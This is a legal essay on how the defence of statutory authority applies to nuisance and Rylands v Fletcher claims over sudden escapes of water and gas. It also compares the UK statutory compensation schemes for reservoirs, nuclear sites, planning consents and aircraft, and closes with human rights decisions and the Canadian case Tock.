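The main objection to the rule is that it makes a few neighbours pay for projects that benefit everyone else. In the example with the expensive silencer, the owner of the house contributes £5,000 a year to the supply of electricity because she happens to live near the plant. The rule also means that neighbours can sue over a nuisance that is cheap to prevent but must live without compensation with one that is very expensive to prevent.

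Klar, in *The Supreme Court of Canada*, discusses a family whose basement flooded when a public storm sewer became blocked. He describes the issue as who should bear the accident costs of an activity carried on for the general benefit. The court used nuisance law to spread the cost widely. Some of the criticism of the inevitability test has come from Canadian judges.

The usual reply is that Parliament chose the project and can provide compensation. A court that awarded damages for inevitable harm would be adding a cost that Parliament had not imposed. Parliament can also hear the people affected. The Commons committee on the first phase of HS2 considered their petitions and recommended a longer tunnel under the Chilterns and better noise protection at Wendover. The government offered some owners near rural parts of the line cash payments between £7,500 and £22,500, depending on how far away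 they lived. A scheme like this can compensate people who cannot afford to sue, or whose loss is too slight to count as a nuisance.

As with the railways, this is a better reason to let the project go ahead than to deny the neighbours compensation. How well it justifies denying compensation depends on whether Parliament really considered who should bear the loss. Parliament had the chance to consider that in detail with HS2. The Gulf Oil Act mostly dealt with land and jetties, and the officials who later approved the refinery's design paid little attention to pollution. Nobody in that process seems to have decided that the village should bear the loss caused by a private company's refinery.

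In the Darlington case, even Blackburn, who did as much as anyone to establish the defence, called it an "injustice" for someone to lose both the right to sue and any compensation. Where Parliament does provide compensation, it can complement the right to sue. Wilde explains that the general compensation legislation covers the inevitable harm for which nobody can sue, while the common law covers harm that the operator could have avoided. In the first version of the example, the owner would claim £2,000 a year under the statute and £3,000 in nuisance.

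Without a compensation provision, the rule also weakens an operator's incentive to look for quieter machinery. An operator liable for all its noise has a reason to look, but one that is immune up to the best feasible level has no such reason once it reaches that level. It may prefer that nobody invents anything better, since a new silencer could make inevitable noise avoidable. Denning's proposal would have dealt with this, but the House of Lords rejected it. Under current law, neighbours depend on Parliament to provide compensation and on judges to make operators prove that the harm was inevitable.

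## Sudden escapes of water and gas

Since the 1890s, English courts have usually excused a company for a sudden escape if it took proper care. This is hard to reconcile with the test in Allen v Gulf Oil, which asks whether the harm was the inevitable result of what Parliament authorised. A refinery smells whenever it runs, so a judge can ask whether any refinery on that site would smell less. A water main, however, may carry water for fifty years before it bursts and floods a row of cellars. Because a company can supply water without flooding cellars, the flood does not look inevitable, and under the Allen test the company should have to pay for it.

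Most claims over sudden escapes of water and gas rely on the rule in Rylands v Fletcher, because the claimant cannot show that anyone was careless. In Transco, Lord Bingham said in the House of Lords that the rule is a sub-species of nuisance, and its main novelty was to cover a single escape instead of a persistent interference. Since the rule does not cover ordinary domestic plumbing, statutory authority matters most for larger installations, such as high-pressure water mains and gas mains, which companies generally build under an Act.

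### Burst mains and a nuisance clause

The Chelsea Waterworks Company had authority from Parliament to lay its mains and a duty to keep up the water supply. A main burst through no negligence of the company and flooded the claimants' premises. The Court of Appeal held in 1894 that the company was not liable. The case summary *Green v Chelsea Waterworks Co* quotes Lord Justice Lindley's warning that Rylands would be "a very oppressive decision" if judges extended it as far as strict logic might require.

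The duty to keep water in the pipes at all hours is the better reason for the result, because a company under that duty cannot drain them whenever it worries that an old joint might fail. Lindley was criticising strict liability in general. His remark would apply equally to a mill owner with a private reservoir, so it does not explain why a company acting under an Act of Parliament should be better off than Rylands was.

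In Charing Cross Electricity Supply Co v Hydraulic Power Co (1914), by contrast, the Court of Appeal held the hydraulic company liable, although it too had not been careless. The company pumped water at high pressure through mains under the streets of London to drive lifts and machinery. A main burst and damaged the electricity company's cables. The hydraulic company's legislation differed from the waterworks company's in two respects. It allowed but did not require the company to keep its mains charged, and it contained a nuisance clause, which provided that nothing in the legislation exempted the company from proceedings for nuisance.

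The nuisance clause explains why the result differed from the one in Vaughan. A student summary, *Charing Cross Electric Supply Co v Hydraulic Power Co*, attributes the result to the lack of a duty alone, but the railway in Vaughan also had no duty, only a power to run locomotives, and it escaped liability for a fire that its sparks caused.

A nuisance clause removes the protection of the statute but leaves an undertaker any other defence. LawNet's *The Colombo Electric Tramway Company v. The Colombo Gas and Water Company* (2016) reports a case about a gas explosion in colonial Ceylon. The court held that the gas company was not exempt from liability for nuisance, because of a section of its incorporating ordinance. The company still won, because the municipal council had caused the leak and the company could neither control the council nor reasonably have foreseen its actions. Strict liability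 under Rylands has the same exception for the acts of strangers.

### Overloaded sewers and exploding gas

The courts extended the approach in *Green* to smaller leaks. In *Longhurst v Metropolitan Water Board* (1948), the House of Lords heard a claim about water that had seeped from a main and disturbed the paving stones in a street. The water board did not know of the danger and had no reason to suspect it. The House held that the board was not liable without negligence because it maintained the main under statutory authority.

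Smeaton v Ilford Corporation (1954) applied the same ideas to sewage. The Public Health Act 1936 required the corporation to provide public sewers and, under section 34, to let householders connect to them. Section 31, a nuisance clause, required local authorities to carry out their sewerage functions without creating a nuisance. So many houses had connected to the foul sewer that it overflowed through a manhole into Mr Smeaton's garden.

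Mr Justice Upjohn dismissed the claim. In a passage that the High Court later quoted in the Mogden case, he said that the nuisance was the overloading, not the sewer, and that the overloading came from the householders' right to connect. The corporation had "no power to prevent the ingress of sewage", so it had neither caused nor continued the nuisance. On that reasoning, the nuisance clause could not help Mr Smeaton. His Rylands claim also failed, because the corporation had not been negligent.

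Upjohn called this kind of accident an "escape", meaning an involuntary release from somewhere not designed to emit sewage, such as a manhole or a burst pipe. He contrasted it with a "discharge" from an outlet built for the purpose. The distinction is useful, but "escape" covers two different kinds of accident. A sewer overflows because other people put too much into it, whereas a water main usually bursts because the company's pipe could not hold the company's own water.

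Ten years later, the Court of Appeal considered an escape of gas in Dunne v North Western Gas Board (1964). A leaking water main in Liverpool had caused a gas main to fracture, and the gas travelled along a sewer and exploded. Several people were injured and sued, but they could not prove negligence. The summary in *Dunne v North Western Gas Board* reproduces the central passage of Lord Justice Sellers's judgment for the court, under which a body with a mandatory obligation is not liable for doing, without negligence, what the statute expressly required or what was "reasonably incidental to that requirement".

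"Reasonably incidental" is much looser than "inevitable". Digging up a road is incidental to supplying gas, and so perhaps is an occasional leak, but a gas board can supply gas without causing an explosion in the street. Sellers also suggested that the mill owners' liability in Rylands could have rested simply on a failure to take reasonable care. Since he thought strict liability was unnecessary even there, he is unlikely to have objected to excluding it from a claim against a public utility.

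### Webster's four rules

*Department of Transport v North West Water Authority* (1984, All England Law Reports) concerned a burst water main that damaged a street. The escape was a nuisance, the water authority had not been negligent, and the parties disputed who should pay for the repair. At first instance, Mr Justice Webster summarised the earlier cases in four propositions, which the House of Lords approved. They cover claims under *Rylands* as well as ordinary nuisance. This table lists them and adds an example of each in the last column.

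| What the statute gives the undertaker | Is there a nuisance clause? | Is the undertaker liable if it was not careless? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty | No | No | Green: burst water main |
| A duty | Yes | No | Smeaton: overloaded sewer |
| A power | No | No | Vaughan: sparks from a locomotive |
| A power | Yes | Yes | Charing Cross: burst hydraulic main |

An undertaker that took care is therefore liable in only one of the four situations, where it was exercising a power and the statute contains a nuisance clause.

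The department relied on a clause in the Public Utilities Street Works Act 1950 that preserved a street authority's right to sue for nuisance despite the enactment that gave an undertaker its power. The Lords held that the clause did not apply, because the burst resulted from the water authority's duty to keep its main under pressure. The authority's power to lay the pipe was not enough to make it apply.

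This makes liability depend on a fine distinction. The authority used a power in laying the main and performed a duty in filling it, and the street would not have flooded unless it had done both. The distinction makes no difference to the people who have to repair the damage. There is some reason to treat the undertakers differently, since the hydraulic company could have shut down a main it could not make safe, while the water authority had to go on supplying its customers. That duty is a reason not to order the authority to stop, but it does not show that the authority should be excused from paying for the damage to the street.

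The second row is also hard to reconcile with the older sewage cases. The Leeds and Llanrwst authorities had duties to drain their districts under Acts that contained nuisance clauses or similar limits. Both lost, although neither claimant relied on carelessness. The UK Supreme Court endorsed those decisions in 2024.

Upjohn's distinction partly reconciles the cases. Leeds and Llanrwst discharged their sewage on purpose, while Ilford's escaped because of connections it could not refuse. The second row is therefore sound for an undertaker that did not create the nuisance, but doubtful as a general rule for one that did. A company whose own water bursts its own pipe is closer to Leeds than to Ilford. The result in the North West Water case can be justified without the wider rule, because the clause there covered only enactments that conferred powers.

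### Can a burst be inevitable?

These cases fit the inevitability test best when we look at the whole network instead of a single pipe. If each kilometre of a well-run network has a one in a thousand chance of bursting in any year, a company with 3,000 kilometres of main should expect three bursts a year. If the bursts are independent, its chance of a year without one is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. Somebody's cellar will almost certainly flood, though nobody can say whose, and a Parliament that orders a company to keep its pipes full must know that.

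Mr Justice Parke reasoned this way about horses on the Yarm road, and Vaughan can be read the same way. Most trains passed the wood without setting it on fire, but if no device could stop every spark, a railway that ran enough trains was bound to start a fire eventually.

But this argument favours large companies. A company with one kilometre of main can expect a burst once in a thousand years, so it could hardly call one inevitable. A company with 3,000 kilometres could call a burst inevitable, even if the two companies' pipes were identical and failed for the same reason. It would be strange if a householder's right to compensation depended on how many other people the company supplied.

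Lord Wilberforce's comparison with the best feasible plant is also difficult to apply. A judge can let the neighbour of a noisy generator recover for the excess decibels. But if better maintenance would have reduced the three bursts to two, one of the three floods was avoidable, and the court may not know which. Either all three owners lose, or the company has to prove, for each burst, that better maintenance would not have prevented it. The second answer is consistent with the usual burden of proof, and it means the court again examines the individual pipe rather than the network.

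A water main may burst because of a flaw in the metal that no practicable inspection would have found, even though the company took every precaution it could. The company can argue that the burst was unavoidable, given what anyone knew and what an inspection would have cost, which are the factors Viscount Dunedin told judges to consider. The flooded householder can reply that supplying water does not require flawed pipes, since every other main in the district supplied it without bursting.

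The company and the householder both use the word "inevitable" correctly, but the company means that it could not have prevented the accident, while the householder means that Parliament's purpose did not require it. These meanings lead to different answers for accidents. For fumes and noise they usually lead to the same answer, because the operator knows what its plant emits and can change the plant or show that it cannot.

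### Ordinary risk or unavoidable harm

On one reading of the escape cases, Parliament authorised the ordinary risk of a carefully run service. It knew that pipes fail, ordered or allowed the company to use them anyway, and cannot have regarded every failure as a wrong. In Transco, Lord Hoffmann presented Green and Dunne this way, as applications of Blackburn's rule in Geddis. This reading also treats similar utilities alike and gives them a standard they can try to meet, since a company can improve its inspections but cannot promise that no pipe will break.

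Supporters can add that judges are poorly placed to create strict liability for utilities. In Cambridge Water, Lord Goff said that Parliament rather than the courts should generally impose strict liability for high-risk operations, because a statute can identify the activities and set precise limits. That is a good argument against extending Rylands, but it has less force here, because the undertaker is asking for an exemption from strict liability that already exists, based on an Act that does not mention that liability.

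The contrary reading is that Parliament authorised only the harm necessary to provide the service. Probe International describes the defence as covering an authorised activity's "unavoidable consequences". The necessity test in the UK Supreme Court's 2014 canal decision supports this reading. A water company can perform its duty without a burst, so under that test it has no right to flood a cellar.

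Bramwell's objection that a railway can both run trains and pay for the fires they cause is especially strong after a sudden escape. The owner of a flooded cellar wants compensation for a flood that is over, and the company can pay her while still supplying water and meeting its duty.

Academic writers have long suspected that the statute influences the outcome of these cases less than judges suggest. Linden argued in 1962 that it was only one of many factors, along with the severity of the damage, the remedy sought, the nature of the defendant and how easily it could have avoided the harm. He returned to the problem in *Strict Liability, Nuisance and Legislative Authorization* (1966). The factors he listed in 1962 fit the escape cases fairly well. The defendants in Green and Dunne provided essential services and had done nothing blameworthy, and the wording of the Acts seems to have mattered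 less to Lindley and Sellers than their dislike of making such a body pay.

The contrary reading is better in principle, because a duty to keep water under pressure does not necessarily imply that the householder must pay for the flood damage. But the first reading has much stronger support in the case law, since the House of Lords approved Webster's propositions and lower courts have to follow them. Australian judges divided over much the same question in Benning v Wong (1969).

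English courts have not been entirely consistent on this point. In Marcic, the Court of Appeal relied on the North West Water case and Allen to hold that Thames had to prove that the flooding was the inevitable consequence of performing its duties, as the Estates Gazette reported. Webster's propositions do not obviously mean this, and the Lords later reversed the decision for other reasons. In another dispute over sewers, the judge refused to strike out claims in nuisance and under Rylands. The Estates Gazette summary says it was "by no means certain" that the authority's statutory powers gave it immunity under the rule.

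### What the Supreme Court left open

The 2024 canal judgment appears to settle the matter in favour of the contrary reading, because the court made inevitability the test and did not require negligence. A claimant with a flooded cellar could argue that whether the company took care is now irrelevant.

But the case was about deliberate discharges into a canal. Nobody claimed under Rylands, and the court did not discuss Green, Charing Cross or Dunne in its account of statutory authority. It mentioned the North West Water case only as an example of a court using "negligence" in a special sense, and did not overrule that decision or say that any of Webster's propositions was wrong.

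The court accepted Smeaton but treated it as a case in which there was no tort to excuse. In its narrow summary of the rule, nobody can sue at common law over an involuntary escape of sewage if the sewer has become too small for reasons outside the authority's control. That covers overloading but not a pipe of adequate size that breaks because of rust, a bad joint or a hidden flaw. The court also accepted that a failure to maintain a sewer can be a nuisance.

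A lower court can follow both decisions by applying "negligence" in its special sense. The undertaker would be excused only if it proved that no feasible precaution, including any reasonable use of its powers, would have prevented the particular escape. This keeps the result in the North West Water case while using the burden and standard that the Supreme Court approved for nuisance. The company with the flawed pipe would still win. Only the Supreme Court can decide that a company should pay for accidents it could not have prevented, and it has not yet had to consider the point.

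### Strict liability becomes liability for carelessness

The householder's one advantage under Rylands is that she does not have to show that anyone was careless. If statutory authority protects every undertaker that took care, she loses that advantage whenever the defendant's Act lacks an effective nuisance clause. She can then recover only from a careless company, which she could already do in negligence.

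*The rule in Rylands v Fletcher* (Lascelles, 1973), a thesis, treats statutory authority as one of five defences to the rule. Lascelles thought the law was moving towards equating Rylands with negligence. The House of Lords refused to merge the two in 2003, but for undertakers with statutory authority, liability under the rule already largely depends on negligence.

How much the householder loses depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. If "negligence" has its special sense, the company must show that it took proper care, so she wins when nobody can discover why the pipe failed. If a judge gives the word its ordinary meaning, as the High Court did in the Mogden case, she must prove the fault herself, even though the company owns the pipe and its workers have probably dug it up and replaced it.

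Lord Hoffmann thought the practical difference was small. He said that an escape not due to a stranger or an unusual natural event will usually suggest negligence, and that most property owners have flood insurance, so these disputes tend to be between insurers. Both points are fair for water mains, which engineers have long understood. They are weaker for a new or poorly understood technology, because a judge cannot readily infer carelessness from an accident if nobody knows how often careful operators have accidents.

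Courts can also demand a good deal of care, as the Privy Council did in Northwestern Utilities v London Guarantee (1936). City workers building a sewer in Edmonton had disturbed a gas main, and gas leaked into a hotel and caused a fire that destroyed it. The gas company's statutory authority protected it from strict liability, but it lost because it should have known about the sewer works and checked its pipe. The Colombo company, by contrast, had escaped liability for a leak caused by the council because it could not have foreseen what the council would do.

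The care taken in responding to a burst main may matter as much as the condition of the pipe. In the High Court of Australia's *Cox Brothers (Australia) Limited v The Commissioner of Waterworks* (1933), a main in Adelaide burst at 11.15 at night and the water began to threaten the plaintiffs' property at half past midnight. The parties disputed whether the commissioner had taken sufficient precautions to find and repair leaks. Under strict liability, a court would not need to examine how quickly anyone answered the telephone or closed a valve.

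People hurt in the Liverpool explosions could not rely on Rylands today, even against a company with no statutory authority, because the rule no longer covers personal injury. The choice between the two readings therefore makes no difference to them under Rylands, but it matters to the owners of damaged buildings, pipes and land.

The choice also affects how to draft a clause meant to keep strict liability. The hydraulic company's Act did this by providing that nothing in it exempted the company from proceedings for nuisance. On Webster's second proposition, the same words might have no effect in an Act that imposes a duty. To make the undertaker pay for accidents that were nobody's fault, the drafter should state that it is liable whether or not it was careless, as Parliament has since done for escapes from water mains.

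## Statutes that say expressly who pays

Section 209 of the *Water Industry Act 1991* reverses the result of the burst-main cases for most householders. An escape of water from a water company's pipe, "however caused", makes the company liable for the loss or damage. The owner of a flooded cellar has to prove only that the water came from the company's pipe and the loss or damage it caused. It does not matter whether the company had a power or a duty, or whether an inspection would have found the flaw in the pipe.

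For other dangerous or disruptive activities, Parliament has removed the defence of statutory authority, capped liability and required insurance, or replaced the claim with compensation. For aircraft noise, it has abolished the claim outright.

### Escapes of water and gas

The company has a defence under section 209 if the escape was wholly the claimant's fault, and a court can reduce the damages if it was partly the claimant's fault. If a contractor's digger broke the main, the company still pays the claimant but can claim a contribution from the contractor. The claimant therefore has one easily identified defendant, and the company pursues anyone else responsible. Trials are also simpler. In a claim over a flood in October 2014, summarised in Keating Chambers' *Jonathan Mortimore v United Utilities Water Ltd* (2018), the company accepted liability and the parties argued only about the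 amount.

The section would not help some of the claimants in the leading cases. Gas suppliers, electricity companies and highway authorities can recover under it only if the water company would have been liable anyway, so they still depend on the older rules about powers, duties and nuisance clauses. Transco, a gas company, would have been no better off if the leaking pipe in Stockport had belonged to a water company. The exception is defensible, since these bodies can insure and all put pipes or cables under the same streets. The section also leaves out sewers, so it does not help people in Mr Marcic's position.

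The rules in *Part II Underground Storage of Gas by Gas Authorities* of the Gas Act 1965 are stricter still, but they apply only to gas that a company stores underground in porous rock. Section 14 makes the company "absolutely liable" for damage that the gas causes, whether it is still in the store or has escaped. The main exception is for damage that people suffer through their own fault. Unlike a defendant to a Rylands claim, the company cannot blame a stranger or an extraordinary natural event. Section 14 also covers death and personal injury, which Rylands does not.

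The same Act requires a minister to authorise the store by an order, but section 4 provides that the order does not excuse the company from nuisance claims. Section 7 compensates landowners in the storage area if the order itself reduces the value of their land, even if no gas leaks. If gas pollutes somebody's water supply, section 15 can require the company to clean the water or provide a free replacement, which may be more useful to a farmer than damages.

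### Reservoirs and the missing defence

On 2 November 1925 a dam burst above Dolgarrog in north Wales, and the flood killed 16 people. The Home Secretary, J. R. Clynes, brought a reservoir safety Bill to the Commons in April 1930. He explained that people living below some reservoirs built under statutory authority could recover damages only by proving negligence, "which is not an easy thing to do" (Hansard, 1930). Some private Acts preserved the owner's strict liability, but many did not. Clause 7 of the Bill preserved it for all new reservoirs built under statutory powers.

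Sir Basil Peto put the water companies' case against the clause. He argued that the companies already employed the best engineers, so a new liability could not make them more careful. He said they would have to insure, and their customers would pay the premiums through higher water charges. He also complained that old and new reservoirs would be subject to different rules.

Peto was probably right about the premiums, but that is a reason to support the clause. Thousands of customers who benefit from a reservoir can bear a small increase in their bills more easily than one family below the dam can bear the loss of its house. His complaint about old reservoirs was fair, and Parliament never addressed it. Schedule 2 to the *Reservoirs Act 1975*, which now contains the rule, covers only reservoirs built after 1930 under powers granted after July 1930. Building under those powers "shall not exonerate"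 the people who manage the reservoir from any proceedings to which they would otherwise have been liable. The owner of a house destroyed by such a reservoir can therefore bring the strict liability claim that the victims of the Bradfield flood lacked.

The Schedule removes a defence but does not create a claim, so the claimant must still have one at common law, which has become narrower since 1930. MPs had the deaths at Dolgarrog in mind, and the Schedule mentions injury as well as damage. But if a dam burst today, the owner of a wrecked house could recover under Rylands without proving negligence, while the family of someone who drowned would probably have to prove it. The Gas Act avoids this problem because it creates its own liability and lists the harms it covers.

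### Nuclear sites: one defendant, a cap and compulsory cover

Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, nobody may run a nuclear reactor on a site without a licence. Only a corporate body can hold the licence, and the holder cannot transfer it. The regulator must attach the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety. Neither the licence nor its conditions give the licensee a defence to claims by its neighbours. Section 7 requires the licensee to ensure that nuclear matter does not injure anyone or damage other people's property, and the licensee is liable for such harm even if it took every precaution.

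The Act also protects everybody else in the industry, because victims can claim only from the licensee, even if another firm's defective valve caused the accident. Lawyers call this channelling. Victims do not have to find out which supplier made the mistake, and insurers need to cover the risk only once. The drawback is that a supplier may pay nothing for its bad work unless its contract with the licensee requires it to.

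Having to rely on the statutory claim can also leave victims worse off. In Merlin v British Nuclear Fuels (1990), a family in Cumbria found radioactive dust from the Sellafield plant in their house, and the house lost much of its value. The judge held that this was not damage to property within the meaning of the Act, so the family recovered nothing.

The operator's liability has a limit, and the operator must have insurance or other funds to cover claims up to that limit. Until the end of 2021 the limit was £140 million, according to *Ratification of the UK's nuclear third party liability regime* (2022). *Nuclear Third Party Liability for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2026), a government call for evidence, gives the present figures. The limit for a power station is €1.1 billion in 2026, having risen by €100 million a year from €700 million in 2022, and it will reach €1.2 billion in 2027.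 It stays at €700 million for some claims, depending on which treaties apply. Less dangerous sites have lower limits, such as €160 million for a fuel factory and €80 million for a research reactor.

Public money is available once the operator's limit is used up. It started at €800 million and falls to €300 million as the operator's share rises, which keeps the total at €1.5 billion (Hogan Lovells, *Changes to liability for nuclear installations*, 2021). Suppose a power station caused €2 billion of damage in 2026. The operator would pay €1.1 billion and the government €400 million, leaving €500 million uncovered. An international fund might cover part of that, because the United Kingdom joined another compensation treaty on 1 January 2026 (*Notice of commencement*, 2026). Victims would depend on Parliament to vote more money for the rest.

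The cap subsidises the nuclear industry because it leaves the worst losses to taxpayers and victims. But without a cap, an operator could still pay only what it and its insurers had. UKGI's *Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ)*, a note on the government's exposure, reports that commercial insurers lack the capacity to cover the whole risk. A smaller guaranteed sum may be worth more to victims than an unlimited claim against an insolvent operator.

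The government has asked whether small modular reactors should have a lower liability limit, in a consultation that closed in June 2026, according to DWF's *Small modular reactors and the UK's nuclear regulatory reset* (2026). A lower limit need not hurt the neighbours, because the treaties require a state that sets one to make up the difference. Part of the cost would move from the operator to the taxpayer. Parliament exempted fusion plants from the licensing system in 2023, so their neighbours will have to rely on the ordinary law unless Parliament provides otherwise.

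### Compensation in place of a claim

The Planning Act 2008 mainly deals with harm from projects that work as intended. It covers major infrastructure such as power stations, railways and, more recently, some data centres. The relevant provisions are in Part 7. When a minister makes an order consenting to a project, section 158 gives the developer statutory authority for whatever the order permits, but only as a defence to nuisance proceedings, so it does not protect the developer against a claim in negligence.

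Section 158 does not mention Rylands v Fletcher. A developer could argue that the section covers a sudden escape, because the rule is a form of nuisance. A claimant could reply that an order to build and run a gas plant does not authorise an explosion. The section also does not mention inevitability. *Planning for nuisance*, an article on the section, suggests that it appears to widen the availability of the defence. The better view is that Parliament used "statutory authority" in its established sense, which includes the inevitability test. Otherwise a developer could choose a needlessly noisy machine and pay only for the fall in land values.

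Where the developer has the defence, section 152 requires compensation. It deals with building (such as driving piles for a power station) separately from use (such as the hum of the station once it is running). For building, section 152(3) uses railway-age rules for people who lose out when a public body builds works near their land without taking any of it. Under those rules, the building work must have reduced the value of the land, and the loss must be one the owner could have sued over if no statute had authorised the work.

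Those rules can also lead to disputes. Squire Patton Boggs (2016) describes a claim by a landowner who had repaired sea defences and blamed the damage on a new harbour at Great Yarmouth. The tribunal had to consider whether the facts would have amounted to a nuisance without the statute, and whether the landowner could claim at all when nobody had used compulsory purchase powers. The second question does not arise under section 152, because it applies to any works the order authorises.

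Section 152 applies Part 1 of the Land Compensation Act 1973 to the forty years of humming. Mrs Brand could not recover compensation for the running of trains, but the 1973 Act compensates owners when the use of new public works reduces the value of their property through noise, vibration, smell, fumes, smoke, artificial light or the discharge of a substance onto the land. It does not cover a spoiled view. Owners must normally wait a year after the works come into use before they claim, which gives valuers some evidence of the effect. A tenant with less than three years left on the lease of a house cannot claim.

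Outside the Planning Act, an owner can usually claim under the 1973 Act only if a statute gives the operator immunity from nuisance claims. The authority could therefore deny having immunity when the owner claims compensation, then assert it when she sues. Under section 17 of the 1973 Act, an authority that defeats a compensation claim by denying immunity cannot rely on that immunity in a later nuisance action over the same harm. Section 152 of the Planning Act does not need this rule because section 158 already settles who has the defence.

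Some orders exclude the defence, at least in part, including those for rail freight interchanges at Daventry and in the West Midlands. But section 152(8) prevents an order from removing or changing the neighbours' compensation. A minister can therefore give a developer immunity only if the developer has to compensate the neighbours. This is much fairer than the implied immunity in Allen, which came with no compensation. Compensation is still worth less than a successful nuisance claim, because the owner cannot get an injunction and the payment reflects the land's loss in value rather than the experience of living beside the plant.

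### Aircraft

Section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982 treats noise and crashes differently. Under section 76(1), nobody can sue in nuisance or trespass merely because an aircraft flies over their property at a reasonable height, or because of the ordinary incidents of the flight, if the pilot obeys the air navigation rules. The operator does not have to prove that the noise was inevitable. In Peires v Bickerton's Aerodromes (2017), the Court of Appeal relied on this immunity to overturn an injunction limiting noisy helicopter training exercises, which a woman living beside the aerodrome had won.

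Under section 76(2), the owner of an aircraft is liable without proof of negligence if the aircraft, or something that falls from it, causes material loss or damage to people or property on the ground. The main exception is for claimants whose own negligence contributed to the damage. Other legislation requires most operators to insure against these claims.

The distinction has some justification, because airlines could not plan routes if every household under a flight path could obtain an injunction, whereas crashes are rare and airlines can insure against them. But this supports removing the right to an injunction, not the right to damages. People can claim compensation under the 1973 Act for a new or altered runway, but not for heavier use of an existing one. A household with twice as many flights overhead as ten years ago may therefore have no claim at all.

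### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Who bears the loss? | Must the claimant prove carelessness? | What stands behind the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning Act 2008 and Land Compensation Act 1973 | The developer or public authority pays for lost land value; the neighbour bears the rest | No | The payer's own assets |
| Reservoirs Act 1975 | Whoever manages the reservoir, if the common law makes them liable | Not for damage to land; probably for death or injury | The manager's assets and any insurance |
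| Water Industry Act 1991, section 209 | The water company | No | The company's assets and any insurance |
| Gas Act 1965, section 14 | The gas company | No | The company's assets and any insurance |
| Nuclear Installations Act 1965 | The operator up to a cap, then the government | No | Compulsory cover, public money and an international fund |
| Civil Aviation Act 1982, noise | The neighbour | Proof would not normally help | Nothing |
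| Civil Aviation Act 1982, damage on the ground | The aircraft's owner | No | Compulsory insurance for most aircraft |

When Parliament has dealt expressly with physical damage from accidents, it has usually made the operator pay even if the operator took care. Judges have generally inferred the opposite from Acts that impose a duty without mentioning accidents. Parliament's later choices do not show that it always meant strict liability in those older Acts, but they weaken any argument that a utility cannot both provide a service and pay for its accidents.

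The last column shows the larger practical difference. A strict liability claim against a water company is worth little if the company cannot pay. Only the nuclear and aviation schemes make cover compulsory, probably because one accident could cost more than the operator owns. Only the nuclear scheme commits public money in advance.

### The human rights check

People who have neither a claim nor compensation may turn to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life and the home, and Article 1 of the First Protocol protects possessions. Both allow a state to interfere for the public good if it strikes a fair balance between that good and the interests of the individuals affected. Courts therefore consider whether a few people are bearing too much of the burden, which is not part of the inevitability test.

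Ruth Hatton and seven others who lived near Heathrow said that a scheme for controlling night flights, introduced in 1993, had made their sleep worse. Section 76 prevented them from suing in nuisance. In Hatton v United Kingdom (2003), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by 12 votes to 5 that the government had not breached Article 8. The court accepted that the government could take account of the economic value of night flights. It also gave weight to evidence that house prices had not fallen, so the residents could move without losing money. But it found a breach of the separate right to an effective remedy, because English judges at the time could ask only whether the scheme was irrational or unlawful, not whether it was a justified interference with the residents' lives.

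In Dennis v Ministry of Defence (2003), decided a few months earlier, the owners of Walcot Hall, a country estate next to RAF Wittering, sued over the noise of Harrier jets in training. The immunity in section 76 does not cover military aircraft, and no Act authorised the nuisance. Mr Justice Buckley, who had decided the Chatham dockyard case, held that the noise was a nuisance but that the public interest required the flying to continue, so he awarded £950,000 in damages instead of an injunction. He thought the owners' human rights supported this result, because it would be unfair for a few people to bear the harm caused by defending everyone.

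Two differences help reconcile the decisions. The Heathrow residents could sell their houses without a loss, whereas the noise had greatly reduced the value of Walcot Hall. In Hatton, the European Court of Human Rights was also reviewing a national policy that affected a very large number of people, and it gave the government considerable latitude. Neither decision establishes a general right to compensation for noise. Together they suggest that an interference is harder to justify if it falls heavily on a few people who cannot move away without losing money.

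The Human Rights Act 1998 brought these rights into domestic law and requires courts to read legislation compatibly with them if possible. As the UK Supreme Court noted in the canal case, the Act protects the two rights that the principle of legality already safeguards, so it adds only a little to the interpretation of general words. If the words are clear, as they are in section 76, a court can declare them incompatible with the Convention but must still apply them.

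The Human Rights Act adds more for people who have no interest in land. A child living with her parents cannot sue in nuisance over a smell, but she has a right to respect for her home. In *Dobson and others v Thames Water Utilities Ltd and another* (2009), the Court of Appeal considered whether such people could recover damages under the Act when the owners of the house already had a claim in nuisance. It held that damages in nuisance would normally be enough for the owners. It did not rule out a separate award to a child, but thought one unlikely to be necessary if her parents had already received damages for the effect on their home.

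A claim for damages under the Act also needs a defendant that is a public authority or performs public functions. Running a refinery would not by itself have made Gulf Oil such a defendant. The villagers at Waterston could still have asked the court to read the company's private Act compatibly with their rights, because that rule of interpretation applies whoever the defendant is.

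## How Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India apply the defence

Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India inherited the English law of nuisance and the rule in Rylands v Fletcher, but their courts have since developed them differently. Canadian and Australian judges still use the inevitability test from Farnworth, and have had to decide how it applies when a statute or licence leaves the operator some choice. Australia's highest court has abolished strict liability under Rylands, while India's has made it stricter for hazardous industries.

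### Canada: Tock and Ryan

The flooded basement that Klar discussed belonged to the Tock family of St John's, Newfoundland, who sued the public board that ran the blocked storm sewer. In *Tock v St John's Metropolitan Area Board* (1989), all six judges of the Supreme Court of Canada found for the family, but they split three ways on the defence. The British Columbia Court of Appeal summarised their opinions in *Thomas v. Rio Tinto Alcan Inc* (2024), a case about a dam.

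Justice Wilson, with two colleagues, would have allowed the defence only where a statute imposed a duty or laid down how to do the work. She reasoned about mere powers much as Lord Watson did in the smallpox hospital case.

Justice La Forest, joined by Chief Justice Dickson, rejected inevitability as a basis for the defence. Anyone who runs enough sewers for long enough will have blockages, so in one sense every flooded basement is inevitable, but that does not explain why the person flooded should pay for the damage. La Forest saw the damage as part of the cost of running sewers, which all their users should share. He would have kept the immunity only where a statute expressly granted it.

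La Forest's reasoning is a good answer to the statistical argument that burst mains are inevitable, because a larger network also has more customers to share the cost. But his rule would have ended implied authority altogether, after more than a century of cases, and only one other judge supported it.

Justice Sopinka, writing alone, kept the traditional defence for both powers and duties but made it hard to prove. A defendant must show that it had no other practicable way to do the work. If it had two ways, "the mere fact that one is considerably less expensive will not avail". If it had only one, it must show that avoiding the nuisance was practically impossible, and proof that it took care is not enough.

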